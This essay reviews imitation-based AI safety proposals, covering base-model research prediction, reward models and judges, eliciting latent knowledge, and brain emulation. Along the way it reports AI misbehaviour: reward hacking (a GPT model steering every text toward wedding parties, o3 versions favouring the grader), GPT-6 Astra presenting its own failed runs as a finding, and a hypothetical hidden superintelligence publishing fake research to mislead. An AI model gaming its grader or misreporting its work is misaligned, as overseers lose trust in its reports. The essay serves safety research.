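That feature can be the quality of the work. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by top human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Since OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers in October 2026, an unusually strong proof has also been evidence of an AI author. The better the research a prompt asks for, the less likely the model is to predict a human author.

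Imitating an ordinary AI writer would mostly make the research worse. The danger comes from prompts that ask for something people are very unlikely to produce. Suppose the model assigns a one in a million probability to people publishing a full alignment solution this year, and a one in 10,000 probability to a hostile superintelligence secretly existing and publishing a fake one to mislead readers. If the prompt presents a solution as already published, the model should assign 99 per cent probability to it being the fake. This holds even if the model has seen no superintelligent writing, as long as it allows for the possibility that such an AI exists. Its imitation of that AI might be manipulative even if it is inaccurate.

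The 99 per cent figure assumes that a hidden superintelligence would almost certainly produce the document in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it could do this if it knew what people would ask for. If the chance of its doing so were only 1 in 10,000, the probability of a fake would fall to 1 per cent. Nobody has a good way to estimate that chance, so we can conclude from this part of the argument that very ambitious prompts are risky, but not how ambitious a prompt must be before the risk is serious.

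### How much text AI writes

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the best measurement of AI text on the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran AI detectors on more than 5 million pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. In August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. That share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 11.6 per cent on the best-connected sites and 27.5 per cent on the least connected. Their estimates for 2019 range from 0.8 to 4.9 per cent depending on the kind of site. There was very little such text in 2019, so errors of a few points probably remain.

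Estimates of how many scientific papers were written with help from language models vary widely. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (August 2026) found an excess of words that language models favour in 89 per cent of open-access biomedical papers by the end of 2025. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged only 2.7 per cent of 7,251 medical articles. Its sample goes back to January 2022, before ChatGPT's release, which explains some of the difference. The maker of another detector, unslop (2026), classed about a third of new papers across ten groups of fields as machine-written. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) quotes the main difficulty with counting words, which is that it requires knowing how common the words would be without language models. Nobody has been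 able to observe that since November 2022.

Many of these papers are by people who used a model to improve their English, which doesn't make an AI the author in the relevant sense. Figures from mathematics are more relevant. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, and that 6 per cent of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures include only papers whose authors disclosed AI use. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found more AI-generated text in review papers than in other papers, so a prompt for a survey of the field is more likely to suggest an AI author than a prompt for a new result.

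The table applies Bayes' rule to several starting shares. The web figures probably overestimate AI authorship because they include human text that AI only edited.

| Share of comparable documents by AI | Probability of an AI author if the prompt is 4 times as likely in AI text | If it is 20 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (substantial AI contribution, mathematics) | 20% | 56% |
| 11.6% (best-connected websites) | 34% | 72% |
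| 24% (all web pages) | 56% | 86% |
| 50% | 80% | 95% |

### Whether models notice who is writing

An ideal predictor would give these probabilities, but real models may be worse at recognising AI text, and they often are when researchers ask them directly. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below a 90 per cent baseline when asked whether they had written a text, and they rarely answered yes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies that disagree. One found that models had some ability to recognise their own text, which further training greatly improved, and another found that models simply picked whichever answer they judged best.

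But a model can respond to an author's style without being able to name the author. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Which model had written the replies accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real conversations, mostly because of writing style. Every judge found one Claude model's transcripts the most realistic. So these models pick up clues about authorship even when asked about something else.

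Models that can detect tests may also detect that a research group is invented. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists made-up names and mock websites among the clues that models mention in their reasoning. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), telling models that they were talking to real users did little to convince them, and contexts in the style of AI researchers raised the estimated probability of a test by 13 to 27 per cent. This matters because AI researchers would be writing the prompts. A predictor that recognises its input as a prompt may continue it with more instructions instead of a paper. Hubinger and colleagues expect AI companies to fix this particular failure, since it would make any model useless.

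Most of this evidence is about whether models can tell tests from real use. Researchers could study the problem more directly by training a small predictor on documents in which every AI author has a harmless habit, such as citing a theorem that doesn't exist, and the best documents are mostly by AI. They would then prompt it for increasingly good human work. If the false citation appeared more often as the requested quality rose, even under human authors' names, that would confirm Hubinger and colleagues' main worry. If the citation stayed rare, real predictors would be less sensitive to quality as a sign of AI authorship than Bayes' rule implies they should be, which would be good news for the proposal.

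### Doing better than the training data

The proposal is useful only if the predicted research is better than what people have already written. Chess provides the clearest evidence that this can happen. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict moves in online games between players rated below a certain limit. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The first model was therefore rated about 500 points above the best players it learned from, a gap that gives the stronger player an expected score of about 95 per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

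This worked only at a very low sampling temperature, where a model nearly always plays the move it has given the highest probability. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in a position, and the rest are split evenly among six blunders. A model that samples moves in these proportions plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, but one that always picks the most likely move plays it every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, a predictor that samples in proportion can't beat the best of its sources, because its average result is the average of theirs. Low temperature acts as a majority vote, which removes individual errors but not shared ones, as do the votes among copies in imitative amplification.

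The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 was no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer individual errors to remove, and they measured lower variety in those games. They also say their results are "just denoising of errors" and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways a model can exceed its sources: choosing the right source for each question, and combining skills that no single source has all of. It shows that both depend on varied training data. Combining skills matters most for research, because a field's unsolved problems are often ones on which its experts share blind spots.

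Low temperature creates a problem here that it doesn't create in chess. If the model assigns a 56 per cent probability to the author being an AI, sampling in proportion to its probabilities still produces human-style documents fairly often. A model that always picks the likeliest next word may instead follow the AI author at every point where the two would differ. Lowering the temperature to make the predictor more capable could therefore also make AI-style output nearly certain, even when an AI author is only slightly more likely.

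### Predicting research that comes later

Another way to get better research is to ask a predictor for papers from the future. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can predict real AI papers from earlier ones. Each model received the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that most influenced a paper, then wrote that paper's title and abstract. Another model scored their similarity to the real title and abstract from 1 to 10.

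| Text compared with the real paper | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random paper from the same category | 1.27 |
| One of the paper's own influential references | 4.31 |
| GPT-5's prediction | 5.64 |
| Prediction by GPT-5 with tools to search earlier papers | 5.86 |
| Paraphrase of the real paper | 10.00 |

GPT-5's prediction gets about a quarter of the way from a reference to a paraphrase, and that is with a big hint. It was told what to build on, and choosing that is a large part of having the idea. An abstract also leaves out nearly all the work. Some predictions were still impressive. One by GPT-5 with tools scored 9, correctly guessing that a paper would find a direction in a model's internal activity that indicates whether the model can answer a question.

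Ajith and colleagues also simulated a year of AI research, adding each predicted paper to the literature that later predictions could build on. The simulated papers were less varied than real ones and became steadily more like one another. They stayed as different from the starting literature as before, so the simulated field was moving, but within a narrow range. This weakens plans to predict decades of progress in one run, though it doesn't rule out predicting one good next step.

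Evidence conflicts on whether models do worse on research they can't have seen. Ajith and colleagues found that overlap between a model's training data and the test period made little difference. In *InquiTree* (2026), all but one of the research agents did worse on papers published after their training data ended. Choosing between ideas may be easier than coming up with them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained to predict which of two ideas would succeed did so at least as well as the leading models.

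Predicting across a much longer gap is harder. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, only on text from before 1931. According to *Introducing talkie*, the model assigns lower probability to descriptions of events after that date than to descriptions of earlier ones, especially for events of the 1950s. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its answers called a second world war unlikely and described a 2026 of steamships and railways. Talkie is small by current standards, but a gap of 96 years would be hard for any predictor.

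### Dates, filters and smaller requests

Dating the prompt to 2015 could exclude AI authors, since AIs wrote hardly any research papers that year. But a full alignment solution in 2015 would be so surprising that the model may instead predict a hoax or the work of a hidden superintelligence. Prompts that describe worlds with few AIs, such as one where a war has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, have the same problem. Such details can lower the probability the model gives to an AI author, but not below the probability it gives to a hidden AI that already exists and can fake the evidence.

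Models also follow dates in prompts only loosely. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to write articles supposedly from the future as if they were written in the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) suggests a reason. Across 13 models, the year implied by their use of verb tenses was, on average, within about a year of the end of their training data. Later knowledge can also appear in text with an earlier date. Llama 2, given a company's 2019 earnings call and told to predict its risks for 2020, mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers could attach true dates and web addresses to all training text, then prompt the model with the date they want in the same format. If prompts dated 2015 still produced later ideas and vocabulary after this training, developers could not rely on dates to exclude AI authors either.

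Another advantage of predicting the past is that the prediction can't change it. A prediction about the future can make itself true, as when traders sell a stock because a model predicts that its price will fall. A predictor could also exploit such effects by steering conversations to make them easier to predict.

Filtering would remove AI text before training. Unslop's maker reports that its detector catches 85 per cent of AI-written academic text and flags 0.4 per cent of human text. If it did as well on a collection that was 24 per cent AI text, that share would fall to about 4.5 per cent. Given a prompt four times as likely in AI text as in human text, the probability of an AI author would fall from 56 to 16 per cent. That is a big improvement, but the remaining AI text would be the text that looks most human. Because some would remain, the model also couldn't learn that AI text never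 appears in its data. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that a hostile AI could get people to write what it wants, which no filter on authorship would catch. To test a filter, researchers could apply it to the collection with the false citations. The filter would fail if requests for excellent human work still produced those citations.

The most modest defence is to ask for work only slightly better than what exists. Developers would write a series of prompts, each asking for better work than the one before, and stop when the results no longer improved. Hubinger and colleagues think this could work up to the level of the best research that people could conceivably produce. To check, developers could label the known authors in the training data as human or AI, then measure the probability the model gives each label after every prompt. The defence fails if quality improves only when the probability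 of an AI author also rises. It also limits how much the proposal can achieve, because rival systems trained with reinforcement learning are not restricted to the level of research that people could produce.

Splitting a project into many small requests has limited benefit because the risk accumulates across them. If each of 100 independent requests has a 1 per cent chance of producing what a hostile AI would write, the chance of this happening at least once is 63 per cent. Feeding the answers into later prompts increases the risk, because the model may recognise them as AI text.

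### After training as an assistant

The argument so far concerns a model trained only to predict, but most people use assistants. An assistant's replies always come after a marker for the assistant's turn, so the author is an AI from the first word. If someone asks it to write as a researcher in 2021 would, it produces an AI's impression of that researcher. Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to have a predictor predict itself or another AI, yet nearly everyone now uses language models this way.

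They think a fine-tuned model might still be a predictor, with the training acting as a kind of permanent prompt, but they are unsure whether this holds for reinforcement learning. Bereska and Gavves believe that reinforcement learning turns the simulator into an agent. The o3 results described earlier, where later versions increasingly favoured the grader, fit Bereska and Gavves's view better. On either view, the training selects text that scores well rather than text a person would have written. The proposal should therefore use a base model, since base models also match human choices more closely than assistants do.

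Base models are harder to work with than fine-tuned ones. Hubinger and colleagues' examples all came from fine-tuned models, because at zero temperature the base version mostly repeated itself or recited memorised text. Giving a base model and the finished model the same problems, as suggested earlier, would show how much this matters. If the base model never produced work as good, the useful research would depend on the later training, and it could no longer be called safe on the grounds that people would have written it.

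## Models that imitate human overseers

Somebody still has to check the research that a predictor writes, along with everything else that AI systems produce. A company whose systems wrote ten million answers a day would need more than 40,000 full-time reviewers to spend two minutes on each. Developers therefore ask people to judge a sample, train a model to predict their judgements, and use that model to judge the rest. In this proposal, the human overseers are the demonstrators and the model is the imitator.

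Developers use models that imitate human overseers as judges, both to check finished work and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Supplying the reward is much harder to do safely, because the system being trained learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly, including outputs it rates highly by mistake.

### How a model learns to judge

In reinforcement learning, the judge is usually a *reward model*. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to B is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the scores. If A scores 2 points more than B, that chance is 88 per cent.

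A single score hides disagreement between people. If 60 per cent of people prefer short answers and 40 per cent prefer full ones, the short answer scores slightly higher, and a system trained hard to maximise that score will give everyone short answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, makes a similar point about tasks with several acceptable trade-offs.

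Developers can also skip the training and give an existing language model written criteria for grading. Such a judge imitates overseers more loosely, since it relies on what it learned in earlier training about how people grade. It is cheap and needs no new labels, and developers now use it widely.

A more ambitious version of the proposal asks the judge to predict what a person would conclude after long reflection, for instance a year of study with any expert help they wanted. This could remove many hasty mistakes. But nobody can spend a year on each of 100,000 answers to supply the training labels, so the judge has to extrapolate from people's quick verdicts to the ones they would reach after long reflection.

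Researchers could test a small part of that extrapolation by collecting people's verdicts on the same questions after ten minutes, a day and a month, then training the judge on the first two sets and having it predict the third. They should also have several people reflect separately. If people who began with the same opinion disagreed widely after a month, the judge would have no single reflective verdict to predict.

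### Mispredicting people, and predicting their mistakes

A judge trained to imitate people can approve bad work for two reasons. It may mispredict what people would say, usually because the work is unlike anything in its training data, or it may correctly predict that people would approve the work by mistake. More labels help with misprediction, but they also make the judge better at reproducing people's mistakes.

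*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard example of a faithful but mistaken judge. An AI runs a vault that contains a diamond. Part of the AI forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch forecast videos and say whether they like the outcome, and a model learns to predict their verdicts. The AI then searches for actions whose forecast video this model rates highly.

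Most of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. Some sequences end with the diamond gone but the camera still showing it. People watching the video can't see the loss, but the predictor must represent it somewhere to have forecast the picture correctly.

The obvious remedy is to ask. Developers could train another part of the network, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* set their answers side by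 side:

| What the camera shows | What happened | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond | It is still there | Yes | Yes |
| A diamond | It is gone | Yes | No |

When people make labelling mistakes, the human simulator imitates them better than the direct translator does. If people label 10,000 videos and get 50 wrong, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator matches only 9,950, so training favours the simulator. If people make no mistakes, the two match the labels equally well, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find.

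There is a reasonable case for optimism, because the predictor has already inferred what happened in the vault, and translating that may be simpler than also modelling how a person reasons from a video. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. One proposed fix was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator says "yes" whenever the picture looks fine. The Alignment Research Center found a counterexample in which the reporter picks at random among the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers vary a great deal without being any more honest.

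Long reflection doesn't solve this problem either. A person who thinks about the same video for a year will reason better about what she saw, but the video still won't contain the missing fact. She would need more sensors or help investigating, which is part of the appeal of the amplified overseers discussed earlier.

To find out which reporter real networks learn, researchers could give the labellers less information than the judge. The labellers might see only a program's description and test results, while the judge also reads the code. The researchers, who know which programs are faulty, would train the judge on the labellers' verdicts and count how often it reports faults that the labellers missed. If it rarely reported them, even though the same network could easily find them when asked to look, it would be behaving as a human simulator. This would be serious evidence against relying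 on imitated overseers wherever people can't see everything that matters.

### Over-optimisation

A judge that rarely mispredicts people can still be a poor target for training. If it greatly overrates one answer in 1,000, it will look almost perfect on ordinary answers. But if a system writes 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is badly overrated, and the system will probably keep that one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early case in which a GPT model's reward model gave high scores to descriptions of wedding parties, and the GPT model learned to steer every text towards one, whatever the prompt.

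In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this effect. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

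The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the imitator's score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats. At 16 nats it is down to 0.8, and at 25 nats nothing is left. On this curve, the gain always disappears at four times the divergence at which it peaked. For reinforcement learning, the last term was β × log d, which makes the decline slower, and the gain lasts until about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

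Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

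The fall is more worrying than the lost gain alone, because it shows that the judge's errors are not ordinary random noise. If they were, a higher score would always mean a better answer on average, though the improvement would be smaller than the increase in score. With as much noise as real variation in quality, half of every apparent improvement would be genuine. The most likely explanation for the fall is that the errors are largest among the unusual answers that optimisation finds.

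*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the experiment's main weakness was using another model as "ground truth". Gao and colleagues measured how badly small models imitate a larger "gold" model, and people may be harder or easier to imitate. Because the gold model was right by definition, the experiment also could not detect the diamond problem, in which the judge imitates the overseer faithfully but the overseer is wrong.

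### Whether over-optimisation persists

Newer training methods have not removed overoptimisation, even though some train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that these methods follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline in quality, and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns more generally that correcting one bias in a reward model redirects optimisation pressure towards others.

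The most informative recent study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), examines how far a given number of labels lets developers optimise. The researchers trained imitators with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They found that the gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results.

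By this formula, 300,000 comparisons support at most about 12.6 nats of divergence from the original model. Diverging further brings no more real improvement and risks making the system worse. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 9 per cent. At two minutes each, the extra 2.7 million comparisons would take 90,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 people.

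Aouad and colleagues' theory makes assumptions that may not suit every kind of oversight. It treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so the judge can't learn a general principle from some answers and apply it to new ones. It also assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing which answers are good, which rules out collecting labels where the judge is weakest. The experiments used real language models, but far smaller ones than a leading developer would use.

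Over-optimisation still happens in 2026, and there is good evidence that labels alone are an expensive way to delay it. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which combining several reward models, or scoring cautiously where data are thin, reduced the damage. It is much less certain how large the problem is when the overseers are people and the judge is a current leading model.

### How often judges agree with people

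Studies of judges usually report how often a judge chooses the same answer as a person. That rate needs a human baseline, because people often disagree about which of two answers is better. *MindTailor* (2026) quotes the usual figures for general chat from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which two people agreed 81 per cent of the time when ties were left out and 63 per cent when "tie" counted as a verdict.

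*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges over about 541,000 judgements. The table shows a few of the judges. The κ column gives agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The last column comes from a different set of questions, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where one answer is objectively correct.

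| Judge | Released | Agreement with experts on chat answers, without ties | κ for the same answers | Picked the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 82.9% | 0.45 | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% |

Norman and colleagues stress the drop from about 85 per cent agreement to a κ of about 0.5, and argue that raw agreement makes model judges look much better than they are. Correcting for chance explains only part of the drop, since 85 per cent agreement gives a κ of 0.70 when two verdicts are equally common. The rest probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. People also agree with each other less often once ties count. Their 63 per cent agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.45 if the three verdicts are equally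 common. Model judges therefore agree with a person on chat answers about as often as another person would, which is a good result for imitation.

The last column is harder to fit into the proposal. In less than two years, judges became far better at recognising correct answers, while their agreement with people's preferences barely changed. We would expect this if they had already reached the noise ceiling for preferences. It also means that judges have recently improved at getting things right rather than at copying people, so a developer who relies on that improvement can't argue that the judge is safe because it does what a person would do.

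Good results in one domain are weak evidence about another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on chat answers and 20th on objective correctness. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which only the largest models agreed reasonably well with human exam graders. Even those models marked too leniently and were sensitive to the complexity of their instructions.

A judge's verdict can also depend on how the question is presented. In earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues, swapping the order of two answers reversed between 25 and 50 per cent of verdicts, depending on the judge. Newer judges are generally better, but two of those that Norman and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, strongly favoured one position even though their verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the answer in that position 62.5 per cent of the time,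 although every answer appeared in both positions. Repeatable verdicts therefore don't show that a judge is accurate. Developers can easily correct for this particular bias by showing each pair in both orders.

Results are mixed for expert work, partly because experts disagree more. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three model judges scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For ratings of comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the models but only 0.09 among the people, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each model's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the three people's average. The study concludes that the model judges follow a pattern that models share instead of following human judgement.

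That conclusion may be slightly too harsh, because the average of three people who agree so little is very noisy. By the standard formula, its correlation with the average of a huge panel would be only about 0.48, so even a perfect imitator of that panel would score no higher, though this ceiling would rise if the three people differed mostly in how generous they were. The judges reached between a third and two thirds of 0.48. This is still poor, but much of the difficulty is that three people don't provide a clear target.

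Other expert studies are more favourable. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts rated the sentencing factors that a model had extracted from 200 cases. Qwen3-32B, the best of three model judges, correlated with the experts almost as well as they did with each other. GPT-4o did worse, possibly because it had seen less Chinese legal text. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which an AI judge and former journal editors both usually preferred peer reviews written by AI to those written by well-paid experts.

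### Judges that prefer their own output

An AI judge that prefers AI writing may therefore be right, but people still do some work better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, so a judge would be mistaken to prefer the models' work to work that met it.

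A judge would have to catch mistakes like one from the previous round of tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A judge that reasoned in the same way would probably have accepted the finding.

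*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own work when judging. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. The study compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model that wrote better answers would not appear biased.

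Every model favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Part of this gap is arithmetical, because a judge that moves its own answer up must move the others down, which makes the other judges look harsher than they are. If all eight judges were equally biased, each would move its own answer up by about 1.07 places. The preference was present with and without detailed marking criteria, and was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

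Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the preference, so brand loyalty doesn't explain it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research suggesting that judges favour familiar text, whichever model wrote it. Ansari and colleagues cite another study, in which judges preferred AI-written clinical answers to human ones largely because of their length and wording. Some long answers scored highly even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

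*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives a more innocent explanation for much of this self-preference. A model that gets a hard question wrong often can't recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore compared each judge's preference for its own answers with its preference for those of a similarly capable model. On a set of mathematics problems, this comparison removed an average of almost 99 per cent of the measured self-preference. But on a broad multiple-choice test, 7 of the 11 models still showed a clear preference for their own answers.

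If a judge and the system it supervises are copies of the same model, the judge will tend to approve the system's mistakes. This could be because it favors its own output or because it fails to recognize the mistakes, but the difference matters little for oversight. Better models may not solve this. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

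Developers can use judges from other companies, or several judges at once. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings more closely than one large judge did. But like voting among copies, a panel can't remove errors its members share, and most model families were trained on much of the same text.

### Retraining on fresh cases

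Defenders of the proposal expect the judge to need retraining. When the system starts producing a new kind of answer, developers can ask people to judge some of those answers, retrain the judge on the new labels, and continue. This applies DAgger, the remedy for compounding error, to oversight. The new labels cover the kinds of answers the judge now has to score, including the overrated ones that the system has learned to write.

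Retraining the judge on new human feedback is a good reply when people can tell that the new answers are bad. Anyone can see that an answer to a tax question should not end with a wedding party, and a few hundred labels might be enough to correct the judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that the improvement shrinks with each round.

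The cost depends mainly on how long people take to judge each comparison. Suppose each round needs 2,000 new comparisons. At five minutes each, that is 167 hours of work, which any large developer could afford. If each comparison takes an expert a full day, as it might for a research project, one round takes almost nine years of one expert's working time. A judge model with prior knowledge of the subject would need fewer labels, but people can't do the labelling in advance, because the answers don't exist until the system has been trained to write them. Training therefore has to wait for people in every round, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to skip some rounds.

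Retraining the judge does not help with the diamond problem. If labellers misjudge the new answers, each round reinforces their mistake in the judge. Retraining could even make the judge worse, because it might at first have noticed a fault that the labellers then taught it to ignore.

### Results that would break the proposal

Many of the faults found so far in models that imitate human overseers need only more labels or better procedures to fix. If a judge model grades legal work badly but improves steadily when trained on a few thousand lawyers' verdicts, developers can fix the problem by collecting those verdicts. They can correct general leniency by comparing the model's grades with people's on a sample. Such results still weaken the proposal, because they make it more expensive and show that nobody should trust a judge model in a field where it hasn't been checked.

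The case for imitating human overseers would be much weaker if a judge model trained to imitate people agreed with them less as the system it judged improved, and retraining didn't restore the agreement. To test this, researchers could have people judge samples of work from a series of increasingly capable systems, retrain the judge at each stage, and measure its agreement with people as a percentage of the agreement between two people. If that figure fell from 95 to 60 per cent over the series and ten times as many labels made little difference, the judge would be failing on the most capable systems, where oversight matters most. The early evidence is mildly encouraging. Gao and colleagues found that a language model five times larger exploited its reward model no more than the smaller one did, but they compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

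The same test should include questions whose answers the researchers know and the overseers don't. Otherwise it could miss a decline in accuracy that the judge and the overseers share, because they could still agree perfectly. If the overseers' accuracy fell towards chance when they assessed the best systems' work, imitating them would be useless, however well the judge did it. The proposal could then work only if the overseers had better tools or more information.

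Judge errors that the judged system learns to exploit are also more dangerous than random ones. Researchers can detect them by comparing how often the judge and people disagree about answers written before and after optimisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the difference the *reward-model generalization gap*. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 1 per cent of answers before optimisation and 20 per cent afterwards. If five rounds of retraining each halve the higher rate, it falls to 0.6 per cent, and the proposal works but requires repeated retraining. If each round removes the old errors but the system finds as many new ones, no amount of retraining makes the judge usable as a source of reward. The judge might still be useful for checking systems that never trained against it. Versions of o3 increasingly favoured what they predicted the grader would reward, which is a reason to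 run this comparison late in training as well as early.

Developers will use the judge's confidence to decide which cases people see. Suppose a judge reviews a million answers and gets 10,000 wrong, and people have time to check the 20,000 it is least confident about. If its confidence is lowest where it is wrong, those 20,000 could include most of the errors. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, they will include only about 200. Norman and colleagues list poor calibration in particular domains among the recurring faults found in surveys of model judges. Developers could fix this if they could measure it in each domain and adjust for it. The proposal would fail if confidence stayed high on new kinds of work while accuracy fell, because people would never see the cases where the judge most needed correcting and would label other answers instead.

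## Whole brain emulation before advanced AI

The proposals so far all train a model on what people do, say or write, and then trust it in situations the training data didn't cover. Whole brain emulation would instead copy the brain that produces the behaviour. Scientists would scan a trustworthy person's brain, build a computer model that works the same way, and run it. If the model did work the same way, it would respond to a new situation as that person would, even if nobody had recorded anyone in that situation.

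*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a *simulation* if it only matches a system's outputs, and an *emulation* if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If a friend asks it about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either recall the memory or admit that it couldn't.

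### Giving trusted researchers more time

The strategy is to emulate a few people before anyone builds AI much smarter than humans, and have them work on AI safety at high speed. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, outlined a plan in 2023 that he thought might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), he discusses it with Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the first technical roadmap for emulation in 2008, and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. Under this plan, the same researchers would get more done before a dangerous system arrived, so safety research would not need better ones.

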